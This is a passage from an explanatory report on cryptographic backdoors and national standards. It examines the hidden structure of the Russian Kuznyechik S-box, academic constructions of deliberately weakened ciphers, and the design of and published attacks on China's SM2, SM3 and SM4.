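Additive cosets are of particular interest to an attacker because XORing any round key into one produces another additive coset. The grouping therefore survives whatever the key is. One known type of backdoor depends on this, but it requires an S-box with additive cosets in both its input and its output, and π has them only in its output.

Streebog gives more cause for concern than Kuznyechik. Its standard describes the linear layer as a 64 × 64 matrix of bits. In *Structure in the S-box of the Russian algorithms (RFC 6986, RFC 7801)*, Perrin (2019) reported that it is an 8 × 8 matrix of bytes, over the same field as π and with the same polynomial. If a row of Streebog's grid has a single non-zero byte and that byte is in the subfield, each of the eight output bytes falls into a multiplicative coset that depends only on the matrix. Perrin could not say what happens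 with several non-zero bytes. XORing in the next round key also scatters multiplicative cosets, so the pattern does not simply repeat from round to round. Perrin left open whether it could be turned into an attack.

Kuznyechik's linear layer uses a different polynomial, so the same argument does not seem to apply to it. Perrin thought it would have made sense for the designers to choose this polynomial to keep the two structures apart, and if they did, they knew about the structure in the S-box. Fomin's 2023 proof that certain sets of blocks cannot pass through a round unchanged is also about Kuznyechik, so it leaves the question about Streebog open. The origin of Streebog's matrix is also an open question, and Perrin still listed it as unknown when he updated *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* in February 2020.

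### Could it be a coincidence?

Four choices determine an 8-bit TKlog. There are 16 possible polynomials, about 2^30.3 sets of constants for κ, 2^8 starting values and 15! (about 2^40.3) versions of s. Together these give about 2^82.6 TKlogs, out of 256! (roughly 2^1684) ways to arrange 256 values in a table. A random arrangement therefore has about a 2^-1601 chance of being a TKlog, which Perrin compares to winning the French lottery 66 times in a row.

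There are about 2^70 affine tables, which consist of a linear function plus a constant and would be useless as S-boxes. TKlogs are only a few thousand times more common. If a supposedly random generator produced an affine table, nobody would attribute it to chance.

π is unusual because short rules describe both a grouping of its inputs and the grouping of outputs to which it sends them. With a random table, if a simple rule describes the input groups, you would normally have to write out the output groups one by one. At an ISO meeting in Tel Aviv in April 2019, the Russian delegation argued, in effect, that every table is equally improbable and that someone who searches for long enough will find a pattern in anything. According to *Meeting Report for the Discussion on Kuznyechik and Streebog* (Yoshida and Hammell, 2019), Vasily Shishkin, who spoke for the design team, said that one can find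 a partition in almost any S-box. This is true in the trivial sense that any table sends any grouping of its inputs to some grouping of its outputs, whether or not a short rule describes the output groups.

In *Anomalies and Vector Space Search*, Bonnetain, Perrin and Tian (2019) proposed a way to measure how unusual an S-box's properties are. A property has an anomaly of *a* if about one random S-box in 2^*a* has it. They concluded that S-boxes actually picked at random all have essentially the same cryptographic properties and lack of structure.

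The length of a table's shortest description gives a test for structure that does not depend on which pattern one was looking for. Perrin discusses this idea in *ISO Update* as the "Kolmogorov anomaly". For π, *GOSTBOX* (Saarinen, 2021) gives a 95-byte DOS program that generates the whole 256-byte table. Fewer than 2^761 programs are that short, and each generates at most one table, so at most one random table in 2^923 has such a program, whatever pattern the program exploits. DOS machine code is also decades older than π, so nobody designed the language to suit it. I think this answers the objection better than the lottery figure, which counts only one kind of pattern.

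The designers searched for a table with good properties, and Tomer Ashur, a Belgian delegate, suspected that something like this made the true probability of a TKlog higher. But searching N random tables can raise the chance of finding one at most N-fold. Even 2^100 attempts, far more than any computer could make, would leave that chance near 2^-1501. The search could therefore explain the structure only if the candidate tables were not random.

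### What the designers say

The designers' explanations have varied. In a 2013 talk on the cipher that became Kuznyechik, Shishkin preferred S-boxes from a random search to those from known families, which, unlike random ones, have an obvious analytical structure. Two years later, after informal conversations with the designers, Saarinen and Brumley reported that the designers had randomised "various building blocks" until a permutation was good enough. Perrin quotes this account in his 2019 talk. It is the easiest to reconcile with a TKlog, because the building blocks could have included a logarithm.

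The fullest written reply is Shishkin and Marshalko (2018), in *A Memo on Kuznyechik S-Box*, which the two editors of the ISO project sent to its working group in September 2018. It came before the TKlog paper and responded to the first decomposition. They wrote that the designers had produced π in 2007 by a pseudorandom search with five criteria:

- no change in the input should lead to any one change in the output too often;
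- no XOR of input bits should track an XOR of output bits too closely;
- the polynomials that describe π and its inverse should have the highest possible degree, 7;
- as few equations of degree 2 or 3 as possible should link inputs to outputs;
- no byte should map to itself.

π does meet these criteria reasonably well. For any change in the input, at most 8 of the 256 inputs give the same change in the output, for example, and no equation of degree 2 links inputs to outputs. "No secret structure was enforced during construction of the S-box," Shishkin and Marshalko wrote. They added that any transformation has many representations, including the AES S-box, and praised the first decomposition as a scientific breakthrough that would help people implement the cipher.

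In Tel Aviv, after the TKlog paper had appeared, Shishkin said that the designers had not known of this construction and had never hidden their method. He said they would have changed the S-box, which he considered suboptimal, if they had known of its properties. The cryptographer Tanja Lange asked how they had sampled the candidates. According to Yoshida and Hammell's record, he replied that they had chosen each candidate one byte at a time, independently, and then checked whether it was a permutation. Taken literally, this method would never have produced a valid S-box, because the chance that 256 random bytes are all different is about 2^-364. Perhaps he meant that they drew bytes without repeats, and his answer was shortened in the minutes.

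Perrin met the alleged designer of the S-box at the next ISO meeting, in Paris in October 2019. According to his paper *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, the man still maintained that the table was random and said he had unfortunately lost the program that generated it. Dunkelman, in *Adventures in Cryptographic Standardization*, also lists the lost code among the Russian arguments from that period, along with a complaint of anti-Russian bias. A random search with five criteria is easy to program again, though, and Lange had already asked Russian scientists to try to reproduce the procedure. Stephan Krenn, an Austrian delegate, noted that outsiders would need more exact thresholds than the memo gave, but the designers could supply those without the old code.

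### Does the structure point to sabotage?

Perrin proposed that drawing random TKlogs and keeping the first with the best differential and linear scores possible for the family would yield a table much like π. He estimated that this takes only about 1,500 attempts. None of the million TKlogs he generated beat π on either score. The procedure fits the claim of a random search in a narrow sense, but that claim leaves out the most important fact, that the search covered a tiny, highly structured family. The procedure also doesn't explain why anyone would choose that family, and a plain logarithm does better on finer measures of resistance to the same attacks.

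The designers' secrecy is the strongest reason for suspicion. Their 2013 talk listed efficient implementation as a design goal, yet engineers had no efficient way to implement π until outsiders reverse-engineered it. The designers also published Streebog's linear layer in a form that concealed its much simpler structure as a matrix over bytes, although such matrices are common and AES uses one. It is hard to see what an honest designer would gain from this secrecy, but habit may be enough to explain it. As Perrin and Bonnetain (2019) point out in *Russian Style (Lack of) Randomness*, American agencies have also published ciphers with unexplained S-boxes, including Skipjack, an NSA design that was once a NIST standard. Earlier analysis had shown that Skipjack's S-box resists linear attacks better than chance would explain, with odds of about 1 in 2^55, so the NSA had apparently hidden an improvement.

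Shishkin argued that it would be "dumb" to plant a weakness in algorithms that protect Russia's own classified information. Lange replied that the United States had recommended Dual_EC_DRBG for government use as well. Official use therefore does not rule out a backdoor. But a state takes a bigger risk with a flaw that outsiders might find in a public table than with one that requires a secret key to exploit. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate who pressed the Russians for an explanation, told the Tel Aviv meeting that he did not think there was a backdoor. Krenn said that the experts were not alleging one and wanted time to study the structure.

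Perrin says he does not know whether the structure is a backdoor. In *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* he raises the possibility that someone else compromised the process that generated the S-box, so the designers could be sincere but wrong. He advises people not to use either algorithm until the designers explain their whole design process. A French delegate, Pascal Paillier, asked in Tel Aviv whether the S-box could be replaced. Shishkin answered that this would be very difficult because Russia and other former Soviet countries had already standardised the algorithms, and a colleague added that a lot of hardware and software already contained them.

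## Can a designer hide a weakness in a cipher, and can anyone show that none is there?

Since 1997 researchers have built ciphers with deliberate weaknesses to see how well they could hide them. Outsiders broke the first attempt within two years. But some designs since 2020 have a backdoor that only the designer can use, and nobody else can establish that it exists. These designs have features that AES, SM4 and Kuznyechik lack. Nobody can prove that a cipher has no weakness, though some kinds of evidence make a backdoor much less likely.

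### A relation hidden in an S-box

*A Family of Trapdoor Ciphers* (Rijmen and Preneel, 1997) used S-boxes with long outputs, such as 64 bits for each 8-bit input. (Rijmen later co-designed AES.) The designer secretly selects some of the 64 output positions and fills the table at random, except at one of the selected positions. The designer sets the bit there so that the selected bits XOR to zero for about 31 of every 32 inputs, compared with about half of the inputs in a random table.

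Someone who knows the selection can use the imbalance to work out parts of the key. In a 16-round cipher with 80-bit blocks, they could find the first and last round keys from about 875 messages in both plain and encrypted form. An outsider who knew the trick but not the selection would apparently have to test 2^64 possibilities, so Rijmen and Preneel called the backdoor undetectable.

*Cryptanalysis of Rijmen-Preneel Trapdoor Ciphers* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 1998) describes a shortcut for finding the secret selection. The attacker picks 64 entries from the table and assumes that the relation holds for all of them. This gives 64 linear equations, which a computer can quickly solve for the selection. The assumption is right about 13% of the time, so 32 attempts succeed almost 99% of the time. A designer could make the relation hold less often, but then the insider would need more data too.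 Wu and colleagues calculated that if the relation were properly hidden in a practical cipher, the insider would need at least 2^64 known messages.

### A grouping that survives encryption

Two French researchers, Bannier and Filiol (2017), in *Partition-Based Trapdoor Ciphers*, built a cipher called BEA-1, which resembles AES but has 80-bit blocks and a 120-bit key. They divided the 2^80 possible blocks into 2^40 additive cosets. They then designed secret S-boxes and a linear layer that keep any two blocks from the same coset together through the whole encryption, whatever the key. (The Russian π lacks the input cosets that this requires.)

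Bannier and Filiol disguised the pattern by changing 80 of the 1,024 entries in three of the S-boxes and 99 in the fourth. The published cipher now agrees with the secret one for only about one block in 2,048, which is still enough for an attack. The insider obtains the encryptions of 65,536 chosen blocks from one coset. About 32 of the results fall into a single coset, whereas an ideal cipher would rarely put even two in the same coset. A laptop can then recover the full key in seconds.

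The usual checks did not reveal the backdoor in BEA-1. Bannier and Filiol, who introduced the cipher in *Mathematical Backdoors in Symmetric Encryption Systems* (2017), calculated that standard differential and linear attacks on ten of its 11 rounds would need at least 2^117 and 2^100 blocks respectively, far more than the number of possible blocks. The cipher also passed NIST's statistical tests for randomness. Bannier and Filiol challenged other cryptographers to find the backdoor and expected somebody to succeed. According to the abstract of Bannier's later talk, *By-design Backdooring of Encryption System*, nobody had shown that the backdoor was easy to detect. This is weak evidence that it is hard to detect, because few people had much reason to try.

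Adding rounds does not always help either. *The role of Boolean functions in hiding sums as trapdoors for some block ciphers* (Aragona, Calderini and Sala, 2014) presents a toy cipher that its designers can break however many rounds it has. The cipher contains a hidden alternative to XOR, and a cipher that looks non-linear under XOR can be linear under the hidden operation.

### Who else could use the weakness?

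BEA-1's backdoor is in its public tables, so a rival's cryptographers could find it and use it too. Other backdoors work only for someone who holds a secret key, which makes them much safer for a state that uses its own algorithm.

Dual_EC_DRBG, the random-number generator that NIST withdrew, uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve. Anyone who knows a certain number linking the points can predict the generator's future output from a short stretch of past output. Everyone else would have to calculate that number from the points, which is as hard as breaking ordinary elliptic-curve cryptography. But someone else can still take over this type of backdoor. In 2015 the American firm Juniper Networks disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that an intruder had replaced one of the points, probably to be able to predict the output.

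GEA-1, a cipher for mobile data from the late 1990s, had a weakness that anyone could use. It has a 64-bit key and three shift registers. Two of the registers hold 64 bits between them, but after initialisation they can be in only about 2^40 joint states instead of 2^64, a loss of 24 bits. An attacker can therefore break the cipher in about 2^40 steps, which takes under 20 minutes at a billion steps per second. When researchers ran about a million trials with random registers, the same two never lost more than 9 bits. *Constructing and Deconstructing Intentional Weaknesses in Symmetric Ciphers* (Beierle, Beyne and colleagues) later gave an efficient way to construct registers with GEA-1's weakness. The designers probably weakened GEA-1 to satisfy European export restrictions.

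The designers kept GEA-1's specification secret, and the public analysis appeared only in 2021. Phones should have dropped the cipher by 2013, but the research team still found it in current Android and iOS models, according to CASA's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists*. Gregor Leander, a member of the team, said that any attacker can exploit such weaknesses and that they are very difficult to remove once in use.

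So when a state protects its own secrets with an algorithm, that is good evidence that the algorithm has no deliberate weakness like GEA-1's, but much weaker evidence that it has no backdoor requiring a secret key, like Dual_EC_DRBG's.

### A block cipher with a secret key for its designer

No one published a convincing backdoor with a key for a block cipher until 2020, when Peyrin and Wang described one in *The MALICIOUS Framework*. They used a tweakable block cipher, which takes a public input called the tweak in addition to the key and the text. Disk encryption, for example, can use the sector number as the tweak, so that the same text encrypts differently in each sector.

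The designer secretly chooses pairs of tweaks and hashes them to get the values that enter the cipher in each round. The designer then builds the linear layers so that, for two chosen texts, the difference between the tweaks cancels the difference between the texts just before every S-box. The S-boxes are the only non-linear part and receive identical inputs, so anyone who knows the secret pairs can predict the difference with certainty through all but the last rounds, which then reveal the key. For one version with a 128-bit key, the attack needs five secret pairs and 12 chosen encryptions.

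Even an outsider who knows how the backdoor works has to find two tweaks whose hashes differ in a specific way. For a good hash function, that is about as hard as finding a collision, and here it would take as long as trying every key. But the insider has to get the victim to encrypt under the secret tweaks, and a victim who logs the tweaks can later identify the pair and use the backdoor too.

Peyrin and Wang's cipher looks odd because its S-boxes act on only part of the block and its linear layers are essentially random. In 2021 Liu, Isobe and Meier also broke several versions of it without finding the backdoor. Beierle and colleagues made more natural designs. One uses the AES round function, which, when no key is added, keeps the left and right halves of the block equal if they start equal. Cryptographers have known about this symmetry since 2004. The designer sets the round constants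 to the hash of a secret tweak. Under that tweak the two halves stay equal until near the end, and a single chosen block reveals 64 bits of the last round key. Under any other tweak the symmetry almost certainly breaks at once.

AES, SM4 and Kuznyechik take only a key and a block, so none of these constructions applies to them directly. A more general reason to doubt that they contain a backdoor with a key is that, as Rijmen and Preneel pointed out, a cipher with a well-hidden backdoor could serve as public-key encryption. Bob publishes the cipher and keeps the backdoor secret. Alice encrypts her message and some standard texts under a random key, and Bob uses the backdoor to recover that key and read the message. Cryptographers have long tried and failed to build public-key encryption from ordinary cipher components, so an agency that had hidden such a backdoor in Kuznyechik or AES would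 have to be well ahead of public research. British intelligence was once ahead in this way, when it invented public-key encryption several years before academics did.

### Innocent-looking constants

Many hash functions contain fixed numbers that only need to look irregular, so a designer could choose them to hide a weakness. SHA-1, an older American standard, uses four such constants, one for every 20 of its 80 steps. In 2014 Albertini and colleagues replaced them with constants chosen to suit a collision they were constructing, and produced pairs of valid files with the same hash under the modified function. (Researchers have since found collisions in the real SHA-1.) AlTawy and Youssef did something similar with Streebog's constants in the same year.

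The insider gets colliding inputs prepared in advance, while an outsider sees constants that look as random as any others. Using these inputs normally risks exposure, because someone may compare the two colliding files. A verifier who holds only hashes, as in Cankaya's proposal for AI data centres, would see only the harmless record and might never learn that another record has the same hash. The harmless record would have to contain the prepared blocks, but those could pass for compressed or encrypted data.

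Designers therefore often take constants from a familiar source, and cryptographers call such constants "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers". SHA-256 uses the fractional parts of the cube roots of the first 64 primes. The cube root of 2 is 1.2599..., and the first 32 bits of its fractional part are 428a2f98 in hexadecimal, which is the first constant. After AlTawy and Youssef's attack, Streebog's designers explained that they had generated its constants by putting 12 natural-language messages through a similar hash function.

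*How to Manipulate Curve Standards*, a 2014 paper by Daniel Bernstein, Tanja Lange and others, showed how much freedom such recipes leave. It deals with elliptic curves, the equations behind public-key algorithms such as SM2. Each standard has to fix the coefficients of its curve, and a designer might know of a weakness that affects only some curves. The designer can start from π, e or another familiar constant, use any of several hash functions, and encode and combine the digits in many ways. Ten options for each of six such details give a million recipes, and the designer can publish only one that produces a weak curve.

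The group demonstrated this by using a respectable-looking procedure to produce a 224-bit curve with the string BADA55 in one of its coefficients. About one in 330,000 random coefficients of that length contains the string. They estimated that a saboteur who followed the style of Brainpool, a German-led set of standard curves, could select a curve with a weakness that only one curve in a million has.

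A designer can steer the constants only so far this way. If a prepared collision required 100 particular bits in the constants, the designer would need about 2^100 plausible recipes, and there are not that many ways to use the cube roots of primes. Free text can be worded in far more ways, but the designer would still have to test each wording. Streebog's 12 messages therefore make it very unlikely that someone tailored the constants to one particular collision, but they do not rule out a search for constants with a more common weakness.

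### Why nobody can prove that a cipher is clean

Beierle and colleagues give a simple example of a backdoor that no examination of a specification could reveal. A designer takes a good tweakable cipher and adds a rule that makes it output the block XORed with the key whenever the hash of the tweak equals a certain number *s*. An honest designer could have added the rule for no good reason and picked *s* at random, and then nobody would know a tweak that triggers it. A dishonest designer would pick the tweak first and publish its hash as *s*, and the specification would look the same.

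Hash functions raise this problem even without an odd rule. Every hash function has collisions because its inputs can be longer than its outputs. The danger is that someone knows one, and no test of the function can show that its designer does not.

A proof that no fast attack exists would make it irrelevant what the designer knows. No cipher or hash function in general use has such a proof. Security proofs for these algorithms assume that some component is strong, or cover only particular types of attack.

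### What could still reassure a rival?

A rival should ask for at least a published design rationale, because it exposes every choice that the designers cannot explain. But a dishonest designer can write one too. Beierle and colleagues did this for Boomslang, a 32-round cipher with a backdoor, justifying each component and giving the usual arguments that it resists differential and linear attacks. Yet someone who knows the secret tweak can recover the 128-bit key from 192 known blocks, with fewer than 2^23 bit operations.

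It helps more if outsiders can rerun the process that produced the constants and tables. Rijmen and Preneel advised "a healthy distrust for other people's pseudo-random generators" and wanted designers to explain exactly how they generated and screened random elements. The designers of the Russian S-box, π, have never provided such an explanation. Even if the process is reproducible, designers can still choose which process to use, as the BADA55 curve shows. For a new algorithm, two states could solve this by generating the constants jointly. Each would commit to a random number before seeing the other's, and they would then XOR the two. Neither state could control the result, but nobody would have analysed the new version for long.

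Another approach is to leave the designer few choices. A designer with only a thousand options is unlikely to find one with a one-in-a-billion weakness. For elliptic curves, designers can state the properties they need and take the curve with the smallest coefficients that has them. *Adapting Rigidity to Symmetric Cryptography* (Dunkelman and Perrin, 2019) proposed a similar requirement for ciphers and hash functions, called "unswervingness". In Beierle and colleagues' summary, every cipher that meets the designers' stated requirements should be secure, so that it does not matter which one they picked. Someone still has to choose those requirements, and unswervingness is hard to achieve because a cipher's security often depends on how its components interact.

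Proofs can exclude particular attacks. *A note on some algebraic trapdoors for block ciphers* (2017), for instance, gives conditions on the S-boxes and linear layer under which a cipher cannot preserve a partition of the kind behind BEA-1. But an exact test for the pattern would miss the partition in BEA-1 itself, because its designers deliberately broke it in 8 to 10 per cent of the S-box entries. Arguments against linear attacks can also mislead. They usually limit how well a linear relation can hold across one S-box and then multiply by the number of S-boxes involved. Posteuca and Ashur (2021), in *How to Backdoor a Cipher*, showed that this can overstate a cipher's security and that a malicious designer can exploit the gap. (Ashur was the Belgian delegate who questioned the odds of a TKlog.)

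Long public analysis is probably the best evidence that a cipher has no hidden weakness, because it does not depend on the designers' honesty or on a list of known attacks. But intelligence agencies may know techniques that the public does not. The designers of DES, the American standard of the 1970s, did not explain its S-boxes at the time, and many people suspected a backdoor. In 1990 Biham and Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which the S-boxes turned out to resist unusually well. The NSA had known about the technique for years. Daemen (2013) notes in *Innovations in symmetric cryptography* that the discovery of linear attacks in 1992 weakened the impression that DES's designers "knew what they were doing".

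The secret knowledge behind DES's S-boxes made the cipher stronger, although its 56-bit key was deliberately short. Another agency with the same head start could have planted a flaw, and the public would have needed about 15 years to discover the technique for finding it. AES has had 28 years of intensive public study since its designers proposed it, while Kuznyechik has been a standard for 11 years and far fewer people have studied it.

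## How do SM2, SM3 and SM4 work, and how closely have they been examined?

SM4 is a block cipher, SM3 is a hash function, and SM2 is a set of public-key methods based on an elliptic curve. The best published attacks on SM4 reach 25 of its 32 rounds, and collision attacks on SM3 appear to reach no more than 20 of its 64 steps. Nobody has published a fast attack on SM2 for ordinary computers, but a large quantum computer would break it. The original specifications did not explain the designers' choices, and some, including the choice of curve for SM2, are still unexplained.

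China's commercial standards also include ZUC and SM9. ZUC is a stream cipher used mainly in mobile networks. It encrypts data by XORing it with a long key-dependent sequence. SM9 is an identity-based scheme, in which a name or e-mail address can serve as someone's public key.

### How SM4 encrypts a block

The cryptographer Lü Shuwang invented SM4, originally called SMS4, to protect wireless networks. A Chinese wireless standard made the cipher compulsory in 2003, and *The SM4 Blockcipher Algorithm And Its Modes Of Operations* (Tse, Wong and Saarinen, 2018) dates its first publication to that year. But according to Wikipedia's *SM4 (cipher)*, China declassified the algorithm only in January 2006, when the regulator issued a separate specification. The likely explanation is that the 2003 standard required the cipher without revealing how it worked. Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of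 public-key cryptography, and George Ledin published an English translation in 2008.

SM4 has a 128-bit block and a 128-bit key, half as long as Kuznyechik's. It splits the block into four 32-bit words, X_0 to X_3. Each of the 32 rounds uses a 32-bit round key, rk, to compute one new word:

X_(i+4) = X_i ⊕ T(X_(i+1) ⊕ X_(i+2) ⊕ X_(i+3) ⊕ rk_i)

T first puts each byte of its input through the S-box. It then XORs the resulting word with four copies of itself, rotated left by 2, 10, 18 and 24 bits.

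The worked example in China's SM4 standard starts with the words 01234567, 89abcdef, fedcba98 and 76543210. XORing the last three gives 01234567, and XORing that with the first round key, f12186f9, gives f002c39e. The S-box changes this to 18e992b1, and XORing the result with rotated copies of itself gives 26d99622. XORing in the first word gives 27fad345, which matches the standard's value for X_4.

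Each round of SM4 replaces a quarter of the block, so 32 rounds replace the whole block eight times. After the last round, the cipher outputs the final four words in reverse order. Decryption is the same process with the round keys in reverse order, so a chip needs only one circuit for both.

SM4 derives its round keys by a process similar to encryption. It XORs the main key with four fixed words, then runs 32 rounds that use different rotations from those in encryption and a constant in each round. The bytes of these constants are successive multiples of 7, modulo 256, which leaves little room for manipulation. The four fixed words look random, and the design criteria that Tse and colleagues list for the key schedule do not explain them.

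### The origin of the SM4 S-box

The specification gave the S-box as a bare table. In 2007 Lü and a team of Chinese and foreign researchers published a short formula that generates it:

S(x) = A(I(A(x) ⊕ d3)) ⊕ d3

Here d3 is a fixed byte written in hexadecimal. A is a linear step that XORs a byte with copies of itself rotated left by 1, 3, 6 and 7 bits. The function I replaces each nonzero byte with its inverse in GF(2^8) and leaves zero unchanged. Multiplication in this field reduces products modulo x^8 + x^7 + x^6 + x^5 + x^4 + x^2 + 1.

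For example, A turns the input 7e into d1, and XORing that with d3 gives 02. The inverse of 02 is fa, because the two multiply to 1. A turns fa into 1b, and XORing that with d3 gives c8, the table's entry for 7e.

The AES S-box also uses inversion in GF(2^8), but with a different polynomial. Cryptographers already knew that inversion resists differential and linear attacks unusually well. For any given change in the input to SM4's S-box, at most 4 of the 256 possible inputs produce the same change in the output, compared with at most 8 for the Russian π. Like the Russian specification, the SM4 specification left out the structure of its S-box, but inversion has an obvious purpose, whereas nobody has found a good reason to build π as a TKlog.

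Tse and colleagues, who drew on a 2016 overview by Lü and others, list the properties of SM4's S-box without giving its formula. They describe it as a 255-term polynomial with "the highest level of complexity" for its size, although a one-line formula produces the same table. Because SM4 and AES both use inversion in their S-boxes, a breakthrough against AES's S-box might also help against SM4. Two states that combined the ciphers would therefore get less independence than the different national origins suggest.

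### Attacks on SM4

Early attacks advanced quickly but unevenly. In 2008 Toz and Dunkelman showed that a 2007 attack on 16 rounds would take longer than trying every key. That same year, Kim, Kim and colleagues reached 22 rounds in *Linear and Differential Cryptanalysis of Reduced SMS4 Block Cipher*. Their linear attack needs 2^117 blocks in both plain and encrypted form, and about 2^110 encryptions plus 2^120 simpler operations.

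A linear attack uses a relation between certain bits of the text before and after many rounds of encryption, one that holds slightly more or less than half the time. The attacker guesses parts of the round keys outside those rounds and checks which guess reveals the imbalance. A 2017 linear attack on 24 rounds of SM4 takes 2^122.6 encryptions and the same number of known blocks. That is about 42 times faster than trying every key, but it requires about one in 42 of all possible blocks. *Improved linear cryptanalysis on 25-round SMS4* (Fu and Jin, 2022) extended linear analysis to 25 rounds, seven short of the full cipher.

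Differential attacks, which trace how a change in the text spreads through the cipher, have reached fewer rounds. A given change passes through one S-box in a predicted way with probability at most 2^-6. Over 23 rounds, it has to pass through at least 22 S-boxes, so a single predicted path succeeds with probability at most 2^-132. Such a path is useless because only 2^128 blocks exist. Attackers therefore predict fewer rounds and guess round keys for the rest. Li and Sun (2025) found that a 19-round prediction previously considered the best possible would lead to an attack slower than brute force. They searched for more useful predictions and reduced the time and memory of the existing 23-round attacks, though the improved attacks require slightly more data.

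Tse and colleagues report the view that SM4 has a larger safety margin than AES because researchers have published attacks on full AES. This comparison overstates SM4's advantage. The ordinary attack on full AES-128 is only about four times faster than brute force, and the stronger attacks apply to versions with longer keys and require encryptions under related keys. If we ignore that small speed-up, a similar share of rounds remains unbroken in all three ciphers: 7 of 32 for SM4, 3 of 10 for AES-128 and 2 of 9 for Kuznyechik.

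### How SM3 hashes a message

Wang Xiaoyun, who had become famous for breaking the older hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, designed SM3 with colleagues. The Chinese regulator, then called OSCCA, published the design in December 2010. The drafters credited in the later national standard came from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state testing centre and the People's Liberation Army's information engineering university, according to *The SM3 Cryptographic Hash Function* by Shen, Lee and colleagues.

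SM3 looks much like SHA-256. Both cut the message into 512-bit blocks, keep a state of eight 32-bit words and run 64 steps per block to produce a 256-bit hash. Both also pad the message with a 1 bit, zeros and the message length.

A block contains 16 words, W_0 to W_15. OSCCA's *SM3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm* (2010) expands them to 68 with the following rule, where ⋘ means rotation to the left:

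W_j = P1(W_(j−16) ⊕ W_(j−9) ⊕ (W_(j−3) ⋘ 15)) ⊕ (W_(j−13) ⋘ 7) ⊕ W_(j−6)

P1 XORs a word with copies of itself rotated by 15 and 23 bits. The text "abc" fills the first word with 61626380, the last word holds the text's length of 24 bits (18 in hexadecimal), and the words between them are zero. The first new word is therefore P1(61626380), which is 9092e200.

SM3 also computes a second series, W′_j = W_j ⊕ W_(j+4). Each step then mixes one word from each series into the state, whose eight words are A to H:

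SS1 = ((A ⋘ 12) + E + (T_j ⋘ j)) ⋘ 7

SS2 = SS1 ⊕ (A ⋘ 12)

TT1 = FF(A, B, C) + D + SS2 + W′_j

TT2 = GG(E, F, G) + H + SS1 + W_j

TT1 becomes the new A. TT2, XORed with copies of itself rotated by 9 and 17 bits, becomes the new E. The other words move along one place, and two of them are also rotated. For the first 16 steps, FF and GG XOR their three inputs. After that, FF takes the majority value at each bit position, and GG uses the bits of E to choose between those of F and G. SHA-256 uses these majority and choice functions from the first step. After 64 steps, SM3 XORs the old state into the new one, whereas SHA-256 adds the two.

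SM3 mixes the message in faster than SHA-256, which uses only one message word per step. But SM3's message expansion uses only XORs and rotations, so it is linear, while SHA-256's also uses additions with carries. An attacker can use linear algebra to find message changes that affect few of SM3's expanded words.

### SM3's constants

SHA-256 derives its 64 step constants and its starting state from roots of primes. SM3 has only two step constants, 79cc4519 and 7a879d8a, which it rotates by one more bit at each step. As Shen and colleagues translate the designer's criteria, each constant should have about as many ones as zeros, no run of five or more ones or four or more zeros, and a form that is easy to remember. The second constant has a run of four zeros, so it breaks the rule on runs, at least as translated. Millions of other words would satisfy the criteria. Shen and colleagues also don't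 say where the eight words of SM3's starting state come from.

In principle, a dishonest designer could have chosen the starting state to suit a prepared collision, as AlTawy and Youssef did with Streebog's constants. Doing this to the full SM3 would require a far better attack than any published. Even when attackers can choose the starting state, published collisions reach only 24 steps, and those need two slightly different starting states.

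In 2012 a team that included researchers in Canada studied a simplified SM3 with XOR in place of its non-linear operations. Because neighbouring constants are rotations of each other, the team could easily construct inputs and outputs related by a rotation. This pattern has not led to an attack on SM3 itself, whose additions and Boolean operations disturb it.

### Attacks on SM3

The main public collision result for SM3 comes from Austria. In *Finding Collisions for Round-Reduced SM3*, Mendel, Nad and Schläffer (2013) adapted a program they had written for SHA-256. They first solved linear equations to find message changes that stay confined to a few steps. The program then searched for a way for the resulting differences to spread through the state and cancel out, fixing one bit at a time and backtracking whenever it reached a contradiction.

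Mendel and colleagues found an actual collision for SM3 reduced to 20 steps, between two messages that differ in ten bits. The search for a suitable pattern took less than an hour on a cluster of 72 machines, and finding messages that followed it took only seconds more. They also produced the 24-step collision with different starting states.

The 20-step record for SM3 appears to have stood since 2013. Over the same period, attacks on SHA-256 advanced from 31 of its 64 steps to 37, most recently in *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Shen and colleagues had already concluded from a similar gap that SM3 is highly resistant, but the gap may also reflect fewer attempts to attack SM3. Zhang and colleagues, who attacked the American function, work in China, so the skills exist where SM3 matters most. Until someone applies the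 newest methods to SM3 with equal effort, the 17-step difference is weak evidence of which function is stronger.

Preimage attacks on SM3 reach 30 steps but are barely faster than brute force. The best takes 2^249 operations instead of 2^256, and the steps it covers start in the middle of the function. Wang and Shen (2013), in *Preimage and pseudo-collision attacks on step-reduced SM3 hash function*, attacked the first 30 steps in about 2^251 operations.

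Cryptanalysts also look for sets of four related inputs that would be hard to find for an ideal function. Finding them doesn't produce collisions, but it can give an early warning of weakness. In *Improved Boomerang Attacks on Round-Reduced SM3 and BLAKE-256*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2013) used this method to reach a record 37 steps of SM3's compression function, in 2^192 time. They also found contradictions in earlier attacks of the same kind. One of the four researchers was Wang Xiaoyun, SM3's designer.

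### How an SM2 signature works

SM2 covers signatures, key exchange and public-key encryption. Its standard curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a 256-bit prime. Any two points can be added to get a third, and repeatedly adding a fixed point G returns to the starting point after n additions. The private key is a secret number d, and the public key is the point P = dG, the sum of d copies of G. Finding d from P would take an ordinary computer about 2^128 steps with the best general method.

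To sign a message, the signer computes a hash, e, of the message together with the signer's identity, the public key and the curve parameters. The signer then picks a fresh random number k and takes x, the first coordinate of the point kG. The signature consists of two numbers:

r = e + x mod n

s = (k − rd) / (1 + d) mod n

The verifier adds r and s to get t, computes the point sG + tP, and checks that e plus the point's first coordinate equals r. This works because multiplying the second equation by 1 + d gives s + (r + s)d = k, so the point is kG. The verifier computes it without knowing k or d.

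The curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17 is small enough to test this by hand. It has 19 points, counting the zero point, and G can be (5, 1). Let d be 7, so P = 7G = (0, 6), and let the hash e be 4.

- **Signing:** With k = 10, kG is (7, 11), so r = 4 + 7 = 11. Then k − rd = 10 − 77 = −67, which is 9 modulo 19. Dividing 9 by 8 modulo 19 gives s = 13, since 8 × 13 = 104 = 9 + 5 × 19.
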